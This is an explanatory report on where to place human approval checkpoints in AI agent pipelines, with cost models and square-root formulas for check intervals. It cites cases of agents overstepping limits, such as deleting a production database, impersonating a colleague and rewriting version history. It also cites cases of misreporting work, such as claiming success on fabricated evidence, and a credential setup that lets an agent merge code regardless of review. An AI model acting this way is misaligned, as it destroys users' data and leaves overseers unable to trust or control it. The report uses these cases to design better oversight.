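# Where to Put Human Approval in Automated Research, Publishing and Software Deployment

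## What a checkpoint is and where it can stand

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out through other software, reads the result and chooses again. The action may be a web search, a command on a computer, a message or a payment. Organisations now link such actions into *agent pipelines*, in which AI agents do most of the steps towards a product such as a research paper, an article or a change to a live computer system. These pipelines can be long. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites one coding agent that ran for 25 hours.

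Someone is still responsible for the product and has to choose when to look at the work. A *checkpoint* is any point where a person looks, whether or not the pipeline waits. A *gate* is a checkpoint where the pipeline stops until a person approves, which gives that person a veto. Other writers use these words more loosely. Luo and Leon-Garcia, for instance, define a checkpoint as any point where execution pauses for permission, clarification or other input, so their term covers a request for a missing password as well as a request for consent.

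Every approval gate takes a person's time and delays the work, but without one, an error may go unnoticed and cause harm. Deciding where to require approval mostly means weighing the time and delay against that harm, and the answer depends on what the pipeline produces.

### Five positions in three pipelines

In a research pipeline, a researcher gives a question to a set of agents, which search the literature, design and run experiments, and write a paper. In a publishing pipeline, an editor gives agents a brief, and they draft an article, edit it and post it on a website. In a software pipeline, an engineer files a ticket (a written request to fix a fault or add a feature), and a coding agent changes the program, tests it and installs the new version on the system that customers use. A person can step in at five points in each pipeline.

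| Position | From question to paper | From brief to article | From ticket to live change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Research question and method | Angle, audience and sources | Intended repair and the files it touches |
| Action approval | Sending a job to a computing cluster | Emailing someone for comment | Running a command that deletes files |
| Gate between stages | Results, before writing starts | Draft, before editing starts | Code, before testing starts |
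| Release gate | Manuscript, before submission | Final text, before publication | Tested change, before it goes live |
| Post-release review | Correction or withdrawal | Correction or removal | Return to the previous version |

*Plan approval* is a gate before work starts, so the person sees only what the agent intends to do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 21 production agent systems, including the coding agent Devin, which submits a plan for review and later submits the finished code for a separate review.

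*Action approval* means that a person approves a single action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows an approval prompt before each command in its default mode. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a more selective arrangement for scientific computing. Agents can freely edit files inside the user's workflow and data directories, but they need approval to write anywhere else in the home directory, because such a write could alter the agent's own permissions. Submitting a workflow always requires approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

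Gates between stages are common in research systems. In the co-pilot mode of *Agent Laboratory* (2025), a person reviews the output of each subtask, such as the literature review, and either lets the agents continue or sends them back with notes. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has a pipeline of 23 stages, with a "Gate-Only" mode that stops at three of them: literature screening, experiment design and a final quality review. The stop at experiment design fits more than one of the five positions, because the design is both the product of one stage and the plan for the next.

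The *release gate* is the last gate before work takes effect outside the pipeline. It often coincides with the *end-of-run review*, the check of the finished work before anyone uses it. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, give a publishing example from n8n, a platform on which people build automations by connecting blocks on a screen. Someone submits a form, a language model writes the content, and the workflow sends a request for approval by email or Slack. It publishes the content if the request is approved and follows a separate branch if it is rejected. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a manager. Any gate needs a rule for what happens when nobody answers, and a rule that published the text after an hour would only delay unapproved text, not stop it.

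*Post-release review* comes after the work has taken effect and relies on *rollback*, which means restoring an earlier state. Engineers can often reinstall an earlier version of a program. An editor can correct an article but cannot reach everyone who read it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that restoring an agent's own state does not undo its effects on outside services, and that the restored agent may repeat a payment. An *irreversible step* is one that rollback cannot fully undo, so review after it can only limit the damage.

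The table is ordered from early to late, but a run can have outside effects before it ends. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a development task. Wang, Li and Tian report that the agent's permissions had been too broad. Only a gate before the deletion or narrower permissions could have stopped it, since a release gate at the end of the task would have come too late.

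### Blocking, informing and co-writing

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes notifications from approval gates, which can look similar on a screen, by sorting an agent's actions into three tiers. In the first, the agent runs searches and calculations without telling anyone. In the second, it modifies files and notifies the user, who can undo the change. In the third, it must wait for explicit approval before deleting data, sending money or publishing. The second tier is a checkpoint without a veto, so its safety depends on the user being able to undo the action. The guide also puts sending an email in this tier, which seems a mistake because the sender can seldom take it back.

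A real veto also depends on access controls that the reviewer never sees. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes an agent that holds the credential for merging code (adding a change to the main version of a program) while a person reviews the change in another tool. The agent can merge the change whatever the person decides. The paper proposes giving the credential instead to a separate component, which acts only if it finds a valid approval tied to that particular action and to the evidence behind it. Recording the approval in a log is not enough, because nothing checks the log before the merge.

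A gate also doesn't have to stop all work. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that suspends an action needing approval while the agent works on other tasks, then resumes it when the answer arrives. This reduces the time lost to waiting, but not the attention that approval requires. Other systems pause only under certain conditions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, lists sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence among the usual triggers. Liu and colleagues include a mechanism that pauses when the system's estimated uncertainty is high, and pauses less often at stages where the researcher nearly always approves. Pausing less often on that basis is risky because a researcher who approves without reading produces the same record as one who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong.

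Approving work is also different from helping with it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes five roles for a user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and takes over some tasks. A consultant gives preferences and direction. An approver mostly responds to choices the agent has already made. In the essay's example, an agent preparing a report would ask a consultant what the report should achieve, but would propose a format to an approver and wait for approval.

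In real interfaces, the person can often change the work as well as approve it. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the person approve an action, reject it or edit its details first. The CoPilot mode of Liu and colleagues involves the researcher at six points, including a workshop for hypotheses and a stage where the researcher helps write the paper. A comparison between CoPilot and Gate-Only therefore measures the combined effect of where the person steps in and how much they contribute. If papers improve under CoPilot, the improvement may come from a good scientist adding ideas, so a manager who only clicks "approve" at the same six points should not expect the same result. Someone who has rewritten a section also can no longer review it independently.

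### Early gates and late gates

The argument for approving early is that intentions are easy to correct before anyone has acted on them. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 actions building a quarterly table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. Asking one question at the second step would have avoided the wasted work.

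They also measured the effect by removing a piece of information from a task's instructions and supplying it at a fixed point in the run. They counted a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that require software tools, agents that never learned the missing goal had a success rate of 0.40. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised the rate to 0.78, close to the 0.80 of agents that had full instructions from the start. Learning it at 30% of the run gave a rate of 0.50, and learning it at 70% gave no benefit. Errors also tend to enter early, at a median of 18% of the way through the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied.

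That is good evidence for settling the goal at the start, but it has limits. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly than the goal did. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real code repairs, supplying the goal 90% of the way through still gave a success rate of 0.71, against 0.46 for never supplying it. On a third benchmark, a simulated office, timing made little difference for goals, and the agents mostly failed even with full instructions. The experimenters also knew exactly what was missing, whereas a person approving a plan has to notice the gap first, and a plan for a quarterly table may well leave out which quarters it uses.

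Early approval becomes a burden when it turns into frequent approval. Wang, Li and Tian observe that a single request to restructure a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts in Claude Code, one for each file write, command and outside call. The developer then cannot do much else while the agent works. This *babysitting* uses up the time the agent was supposed to save. It also wears down the developer's attention until they start *rubber-stamping*, or approving requests without examining them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* predicts that users faced with too many gates will abandon the agent.

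A late gate interrupts the person once and lets them judge the finished work that will go out. A plan can read well and still fail, and some faults appear only when the experiment runs or the page loads. Plans can also change after approval. When an experiment shows that an approach is fundamentally flawed, the system of Liu and colleagues forms new hypotheses, so the final paper may not follow the plan the researcher approved.

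A late gate cannot recover the work already done on a wrong assumption. In the simulated office, Gulati and colleagues estimated the share of actions taken before the clarification that a fully informed agent would not have taken. That share rose from zero when the clarification came at 10% of the run to about 22% when it came at 90%. They treat this estimate as an upper limit because some of the extra exploration may have been useful.

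A reviewer at a single final gate is also under pressure to approve. The money has been spent, the product looks finished, and refusing it means incurring the *redo cost*, the time or money needed to repeat work that rested on an error. A doubtful result can then look good enough. Rubber-stamping is therefore a risk in both arrangements, because reviewers tire when there are many gates and are reluctant to waste finished work when there is only one. A pipeline can have a gate at each end, as Devin does, and the number worth adding between them depends on how often errors occur, their redo cost, and how many of them a reviewer catches.

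### What builders do at present

Tang and colleagues analysed 6,003 public n8n workflows that use language models and traced where the model's output could go. In 167 of them (2.78%), they found a person between the output and an action on an outside service, such as sending a message or writing to a database. In 26.52%, the output reached such an action directly, and in 41.80% it passed only through software logic, such as a format check or a branching rule. They detected no path to an outside action in 22.71% and could not trace the rest. Among the workflows with a detected outside action, the share with a person in between is still only about 3.9%.

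The counting rules could make the figure too low or too high. The researchers required strong signs of human control, such as a dedicated approval block or the phrase "wait for approval". They did not accept the word "review" alone, so they may have missed some gates. They also left out control that happens outside the workflow. For example, one template saves its replies as Gmail drafts, which a person still has to send. But they counted a workflow as human-gated if one path had a gate, even if its other paths had none. A larger limitation is that the sample consists of templates people chose to share, many of them probably tutorials or demonstrations, and a company that adopts one may add or remove an approval step. The 2.78% therefore describes published designs and does not measure how often a person approves anything in a working business.

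The other study points towards close supervision. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and kept the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use. Among the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their system ran before a person intervened, 68% (about 41) said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of around 12 percentage points either way, and this one was not random. The researchers recruited through agent-building events, an online course and their own professional networks, and they warn against reading the results as fixed estimates of prevalence. The survey also closed in October 2025, and some agents now run for a day or more, so ten steps is probably too low for current practice.

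The wording of the question matters more than any of this, because it asked how many steps an agent can execute "until user input is required". That input may be an approval, the next request or a missing detail. The survey also allowed the "user" to be another piece of software, though more than nine in ten of the systems served people. An agent that answers a question in four steps and waits for the next one falls within the 68% without offering anyone a veto. A short n8n workflow can also take three steps and publish without approval. The two findings are therefore compatible, because one concerns how far an agent runs before it needs a person and the other concerns whether a person can stop an outside action.

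Some of the supervision that Pan and colleagues found in interviews doesn't fit either number well. At one organisation, the agent recommends a repair to a live system and an engineer carries it out, which works as a release gate without an approval button. Approval features are widespread in commercial agents. Wang, Li and Tian found some form of approval during the run in 15 of the 21 production systems they examined. But several of those products also let the user choose "always allow", which removes the gate for that kind of action from then on.

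## Mapping a pipeline: where errors begin and where they can no longer be undone

A human approval step can stop an error only if it comes after a person could notice the error and before its effects become irreversible. Finding those two points requires mapping the pipeline before choosing where to put approval steps.

Wang and colleagues, whose study of failed runs supplied the figure on early errors above, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside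 the agent. Requiring approval only for changes to user accounts would have interrupted the run once, before any harm, while requiring it for every action would have meant 98 interruptions.

### Four passes over the pipeline

1. List every step, including those that ordinary software performs, and write down what each step hands to the next.
2. At each step, mark the errors that could enter there, such as a misread request, a false assumption, an invented fact or a faulty calculation.
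3. For each error, mark where evidence against it first exists, and where someone would notice it without looking for it.
4. Mark every step whose effects leave the pipeline. Note whether anyone can reverse them, who that is and how long it would take.

Logs of past runs are the best material for the second and third passes. The first pass includes ordinary software because that software can introduce errors that no agent made. In one set of 58 failed runs that Wang and colleagues scanned, the model provider's content filter had cut off the coordinating agent in 26 of them. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

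### Where errors enter and where they show

Their main study covers 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task. Most of the tasks were questions that required searching the web or reading files. For each run, an annotator read the whole log and recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure. In the 88 runs from the larger of two collections, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run.

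The symptom is the step where the system issued its wrong answer or the run stopped, so the gap measures how much of the run followed the error, not how long the error was impossible to spot. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 32 of those the evidence was there when the error entered. In 88% of the 68, the evidence had reached an agent that did nothing with it. One verifying agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. A person at a gate who sees only the agent's summary would also miss such evidence, so the map should record where the raw evidence is.

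An agent or a checking tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs, but no response in any run fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. Someone who rejects work at a gate therefore needs to say which assumption to drop, since "try again" may produce the same error in another form.

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the plan, the task description or the stopping rule was at fault, and a restored agent would have followed it again. The annotator judged that human review would have reached the error in 31 runs, and that an independent AI judge reading the unused evidence would have reached it in 70. Nobody reran the tasks with either control in place, so these are estimates from reading logs.

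The study has other limits. An AI model, Claude, did all the annotation, and no human annotators repeated it. The larger collection came with human labels for the step whose correction would have saved the run, and Claude's choice fell within one step of that label in 59% of cases. Claude's choice was earlier than the label in 37 runs and later in 11, partly because the instructions asked for the earliest fault, so the 0.18 figure is probably biased early. In 34 runs a second, independent fault also contributed, so correcting the first might not have saved them. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often successful runs also contain ignored evidence. Both collections date from 2025, and their agents are much less capable than current ones. In 92 of the runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so the sample provides almost no evidence about irreversible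 steps.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study that Wang and colleagues cite, finds a similar pattern in a different kind of work. It examined 1,794 runs of coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents perform by typing commands. An AI model drafted the labels and two people finalised them. The 1,184 failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The decisive error, meaning the one that led to the failure in hindsight, came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign came at about step 16.

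In one run, the command to move into the repository's folder failed at step 2 without an error message. The agent built an entire website in the wrong folder and learned of the mistake only at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not in a repository. Checking the current folder at step 3 would have exposed the error.

Zhao and colleagues also marked the point after which the agent never recovered. It came a median of one step after the decisive error, although 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. This interval describes what agents managed without help, so it doesn't necessarily mean that every error needs a gate almost immediately after it. In the website example, the agent stopped correcting itself long before the damage became permanent, if it ever did. A person who found the website in the wrong folder at step 23 could still have moved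 it.

Even among the successful runs, 71% included at least one error that the agent recovered from. A gate that stopped at every error would often interrupt an agent about to fix its own mistake. But in 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success on fabricated evidence, so an agent's report that it has finished is an unreliable way to detect errors.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a separate AI model could spot these failures by reading the log up to a given step. The model caught 18.2% of the runs that had passed the point of no recovery when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was also given the requirements. Human reviewers probably also need the requirements beside the work. These agents, too, used models from 2025, so the step numbers matter less than the order of events.

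### What restoring a file leaves untouched

The fourth pass needs a way to grade effects. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions by what they do to the outside world. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is *reversible*, because deleting it restores the earlier state exactly. Booking a ticket is *compensable*, because cancelling makes up for the booking but may cost a fee. Settling a payment and deleting the only copy of some data are *irreversible*.

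Sources disagree about whether a sent message can be undone. Zhai and colleagues call an email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a mistaken notification the same way. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in its most irreversible class, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Both views can be right, because whether a correction is enough depends on the content. A second email can correct a wrong meeting time, but it cannot make anyone forget a leaked list of salaries. The map should therefore grade the reversibility of each message an agent may send, not just that of the email tool.

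Restoring the agent or its files cannot recall a payment or a message, because one is in a bank's records and the other in someone's inbox. Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for exact restoration:

- a complete record of the earlier state exists;
- whoever acted can put that state back without anyone else's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A settled payment usually fails the second condition and a delivered message fails the third.

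Even a file that passes all three can be hard to restore safely. In their experiments, Waghmare and Sufi let a second writer edit a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring a saved copy of the whole file brought back the original text and erased the second writer's work. A merge kept both when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. A step can therefore become harder to undo as other people build on its result.

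Database engineers addressed a similar problem in long transactions in 1987 with the *saga*, which pairs each step with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes an agent system, SagaLLM, that prepares such actions while it builds the workflow. But a language model writes them, so someone should test them before relying on them. Rollback of any sort is still rare in research on long-running agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found it in 27 of 435 works, and that count includes systems that only revert an agent's memory.

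Irreversible steps appear to be a minority. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can call and judged that 333 (62%) change nothing, while 115 (21%) belong in the most irreversible class. These labels are not very reliable, though. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI model's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe. Their classifier sensibly treats any unrecognised tool as irreversible, and a hand-drawn map can follow the same rule.

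Counting tools also says little about what happens in a run. Zhai and colleagues define a task's *reversibility ratio* as

ρ = (tools with no effect or an exactly reversible one) ÷ (all tools available).

An agent with twelve tools, nine of them harmless in this sense, has a ratio ρ of 0.75. They infer that a run of *n* actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)*n* actions costly to undo, or 25 in a run of 100. That doesn't follow if the agent uses its harmless tools more often than the others, as the agent that renamed its account did.

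Records of real work are more informative. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. In 90.5% of episodes, only effort or trust was lost, and in 8.44% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. The damage was hard to reverse in 11 episodes (0.07%). For example, agents finalised a release without confirmation, or rewrote a project's version history and deleted unsaved work. Nine of the 11 episodes affected the wider project or something outside it.

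Those developers were supervising, which probably kept the figure low. More than nine in ten of the visible repairs came only after a developer objected, and errors that nobody noticed are missing from the logs. The AI model that graded severity also matched the experts' grade in only 64% of a test sample. The figure for an unattended pipeline could be higher than 0.07%. Still, the serious cases happened at steps that are easy to identify in advance, so a few well-placed gates could cover many of them.

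### Whether late fixes cost more

Most errors never cause permanent damage. For these, the map needs to show how much work it would take to redo each step. A well-known rule in software engineering is that problems become harder to fix the later they are found. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, write that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than fixing it during requirements and design, though they give a ratio nearer 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. The rule goes back to a curve in Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. According to O'Reilly's *How Much Architecting Is Enough?*, the curve summarises studies of large projects at IBM, GTE, TRW and Bell Labs in the 1970s.

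The evidence behind the curve is thin. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every citation of the effect to Boehm's book or related works, and the data points from the original studies are unpublished. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) reports Laurent Bossavit's harsher argument that Boehm's sources do not support the curve and that one of them found a 2 to 1 ratio in the opposite direction.

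Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers logged their working time in minutes. They grouped defects by the phase that introduced them and compared how long they took to resolve in later phases.

| Phase that introduced the defect | Median fix at first review | Median fix in system test |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
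| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Coding | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The only significant difference was for defects from planning, which took 8 minutes to resolve in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing.

This is strong evidence against a steep rise during development, at least in projects like these. Delay can still lengthen some fixes, though. Fix times varied widely, and the slowest tenth of requirements defects took at least 126 minutes to fix in system test, against 42 at the first review. The projects were mostly small, with a median length of about two months, and all used the Team Software Process, a method that builds in early reviews. The data also stop before delivery, so they cannot be used to test the claim about fixes after delivery. Jones, in *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original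 mistake*, found a mild rise among 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project. Fix time grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases between mistake and discovery, so a defect found four phases after the mistake took about twice as long to fix as one found one phase after.

When mapping an agent pipeline, it is safer to estimate rework from the pipeline's own records than from the hundredfold rule or the nearly flat one. Both rules describe programmers' repair work, whereas an error in an agent pipeline may require rerunning every later step, which can take little time or money for text and a lot for experiments. If a false assumption enters one hour into a six-hour run and a person finds it at the end, up to five hours of work may need repeating. The map should list harm outside the pipeline, such as a customer's lost data, separately, because it begins when an action takes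 effect there and does not depend on how long the run has lasted.

### Three pipelines mapped

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) documents accidents in building its own dataset, which records market reactions to economic announcements. The detector divided each two-minute price move by the standard deviation of one-second moves. If prices move at random, the typical move grows with the square root of time, so a two-minute move is about √120, or 11, times as large as a one-second move. A threshold of 10 was therefore only 10/√120 = 0.91 standard deviations of two-minute moves, and random movement alone exceeds that in 36% of ordinary periods. This error produced 487 false detections for inflation announcements.

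The software example starts from a case in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. A developer wanted to allow empty values in one database column, and the agent expanded this small change into a full migration (a restructuring of the database). The live run in the table and the whole publishing example are hypothetical.

| | Research: market dataset | Publishing: article and newsletter | Software: database change |
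|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Build detector, find reactions, analyse, write, submit | Brief, research, draft, edit, post, email subscribers | Read ticket, write change, test, run on live database |
| Where the error enters | Detector formula omits the scaling | Draft includes an invented quotation | Agent expands the change beyond the request |
| Where evidence first exists | Trial of the detector on ordinary periods | Interview transcript, once the draft exists | List of proposed changes, before testing |
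| Where it shows if nobody looks | Another team fails to reproduce the result | The person quoted complains | Customers find records missing |
| First effect outside | Submission of the paper | Posting on the website | Migration of live records |
| What someone can undo | Withdraw the paper, but not copies of the data | Correct the page, but not sent emails | Restore a backup, but lose orders placed since |
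| Work to redo if found at the last gate | Detection, analysis and writing | One passage and its editing | The change and its tests |

In the research pipeline, a gate before submission would keep the error from readers, but nearly all the work would need repeating. Testing the detector before the analysis would avoid that. The publishing pipeline has little to redo, so one gate before posting may be enough if the editor has the transcript. In the software pipeline, the approver can compare the list of changes with the ticket before any test runs, and has a last chance to refuse just before the migration.

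Sometimes changing the order of steps takes less work than adding a gate. If the newsletter goes out a few hours after the article, an editor who learns of the false quotation in that time can correct the page and stop the email.

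## Calculating how often to stop

Once a team has mapped its pipeline and knows how long a check takes, it can calculate how many checks are worth having. The calculation is simplest when redoing the work fixes every error, so irreversible steps need separate treatment.

### Finding the cheapest schedule

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem, in which the best schedule is the one that leads to a correct result in the least time. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each, such as planning a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. In all 40 trials, people compared the final screen with what they had wanted (*confirm*). In 35 they went back through the steps to look for the first mistake (*diagnose*), and in 33 they told the agent how to fix it (*correct*). The agent then ran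 again from the faulty step (*redo*).

Their model puts a time on each part of this cycle. Suppose a person has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the agent runs on to step *j* before the next check. Write *a*ₘ for the probability that the agent gets step *m* right, and assume that one wrong step spoils all the later ones. The chance that everything is right at the check is then

P(i, j) = aᵢ₊₁ × aᵢ₊₂ × … × aⱼ.

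The chance that every step succeeds falls quickly as steps are added. If ten steps each succeed 90% of the time, all ten succeed only 35% of the time. The chance that the first error occurs at step *m*, F(m), is the product of the success rates from step *i* + 1 to step *m* − 1, multiplied by (1 − aₘ).

The expected time from step *i* to the end of the task, if the next check comes after step *j*, is

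T[i, j] = confirm + P(i, j) × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)],

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. V(j) is the lowest expected time from a confirmed step *j* to the end, with the best choice of later checks. The first term is the check itself, and the second covers the case where all is well. The third covers each possible first error: the person inspects steps *i* + 1 to *m* and explains the mistake, and the agent repeats steps *m* to *j*. The repeated steps can fail again, so the person is sure only of the steps before *m*, and the remaining time is V(m − 1). The formula leaves out the first run of each step, which takes the same time under every schedule.

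Dynamic programming solves for V(j) by starting at the last step and working backwards, because V(j) depends mostly on what happens after step *j*. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with five steps whose success rates are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. They leave out correction time because someone has to correct every error, no matter when it is found.

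With only step 5 left to run, the sole option is to check after it:

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)).

The check takes one unit. There is also a 15% chance of having to inspect the step, run it again and return to the same position, which is why V(4) appears on both sides of the equation. Solving for V(4) gives 1.3/0.85, or 1.53 units. With steps 4 and 5 left, checking after each step takes 3.06 units on average, while running both and checking once takes 2.39, so a single check is better.

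Continuing back to the start gives a schedule with checks after steps 2 and 5 and an expected time of 7.5 units. Checking after every step would take 9.0 units, and checking only at the end would take 9.7. The early check is worth the time because the first two steps are the least reliable, and the chance of an error by the end of step 2 is already 51%. The schedule also depends on what the person finds. If step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong, the best next check comes after step 3.

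The best number of checks depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In a simulated 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues assumed that a check took 10 seconds, diagnosis 3 seconds a step and redoing 10 seconds a step. The best schedule had a check after nearly every step when the success rate per step was 0.70 or less, and only one check, at the end, when it was 0.99. When they made four neighbouring steps less reliable than the others, the checks moved closer together there.

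### Testing the schedule on people

To compare schedules fairly, the researchers built a simulated agent with fixed running times and errors planted in advance. They recruited 48 people from a university community to supervise it on three tasks: filling a shopping cart (8 steps), editing an image (12 steps) and playing a cooking game (16 steps). Each person did every task twice with different content, once with the model's schedule and once with a check only at the end.

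The model's schedule cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. People spent more time confirming, but diagnosis time fell by 17% and redo time by 22%. Afterwards, 39 of the 48 people (81%) said they preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred a single check at the end.

The saving came almost entirely from early errors. Intermediate checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the error was near the start and about 2% when it was in the middle, but added 4.5% when it was late. Every paired trial behind the 13.54% saving contained an error. At the success rates the researchers used in the model, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks would only add time to those runs, so the average saving over all runs would probably be smaller. The researchers also assumed that a check reveals every error, but people in the first study missed an error in 5 of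 the 40 trials.

Zhou and colleagues also compared their schedule with random ones, using 5,000 simulated runs for each. Too few checks led to a lot of repeated work, and too many took more time than they saved. Their schedule was only slightly faster than the best random schedule, which had the same number of checks. When all steps are about equally reliable, as they were in these simulations, the number of checks matters much more than their exact positions, so a simple formula for the spacing is enough.

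### A square-root rule for hidden errors

Suppose an agent makes *r* errors per hour of work and nobody notices them until the next check. A reviewer who finds an error sends back everything done since the previous check. Let *C* be the hours a check takes, and let *T* now be the hours of work between checks.

Checking adds C/T hours to each hour of work. An interval contains an error with a probability of about rT, and repeating the interval takes T hours. Errors therefore add about rT² hours per interval, or rT per hour of work. The total is

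overhead ≈ C/T + rT.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting the derivative, −C/T² + r, to zero gives the best interval:

T = √(C/r).

At this point the two terms are equal and the overhead is 2√(Cr). An agent that makes four times as many errors needs checks twice as often.

An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the overhead by only a quarter, so a team can round the calculated interval to a convenient break in the work.

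Supercomputer engineers have a similar formula for how often a program should save its state in case the machine crashes. They call each saved state a checkpoint, though no person looks at it. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) gives two versions of the formula, J. W. Young's from 1974 and a refinement by J. T. Daly. Both come close to √(2C/r) when saving and recovery are quick compared with the time between crashes.

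The extra 2 reflects how soon someone notices the failure. A crash stops the work at once, on average halfway through an interval, so it wastes T/2 hours. After a hidden error, the agent keeps working until the check, so the error wastes all T hours. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) note in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* that the standard formula holds when detecting an error takes much less time than the interval between saved states. Detection is seldom that fast for a false assumption in a research plan or an invented quotation in an article.

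If the reviewer can find where the error entered and keep the earlier work, as in the cycle of Zhou and colleagues, the agent repeats only half the interval on average, so the 2 returns to the formula. However, finding the error takes time.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive an exact version for agents that work in steps. If each step fails with probability ε, a stretch of *k* steps passes with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so it needs 1/(1 − ε)ᵏ attempts on average. Each attempt costs *k* steps plus a check of cost *c*. The average cost of a finished step is therefore

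(1 + c/k) / (1 − ε)ᵏ.

When errors are rare and checks are cheap, this is lowest near k = √(c/ε), which is the square-root rule again.

The researchers tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, using 16-step chains of arithmetic. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong, and a program checked the results without mistakes. The researchers set the cost of a check at 1, 4 and 16 times the cost of a step. The formula predicted that the cheapest of the intervals they tried would be 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, and the measurements matched each time. This is good evidence for the formula's arithmetic, but the test used a perfect checker whose cost did not depend on how much work it checked.

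A person usually takes longer to check more work. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the average confirmation took 38% less time with intermediate checks, because people had fewer steps to consider. Zhao, Guo and colleagues show that if a check takes a fixed amount of time plus some time for each step, the best interval between checks depends mainly on the fixed time. For a person, the fixed time includes stopping other work and remembering what the agent was doing. Without it, checking after every step would be best, since reading the work in small pieces would take no longer than reading it all at once.

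Automated checks that take little work can make human reviews less frequent. In a worked example from the same paper, an agent gets 5% of steps wrong, and a perfect review takes as much work as two steps. With reviews alone, the best interval is about 5 steps, and each finished step takes the work of 1.81 steps on average. If every step is followed by an automated check that takes a fifth of the work of a step, accepts 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones, the best interval between reviews rises to 51 steps and the average work per finished step falls to 1.41 steps. Few automated checks of research or writing catch 99% of errors, so the gain there would be smaller.

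### Estimating the error rate from time horizons

The square-root rule needs an error rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure from which one can estimate it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent takes.

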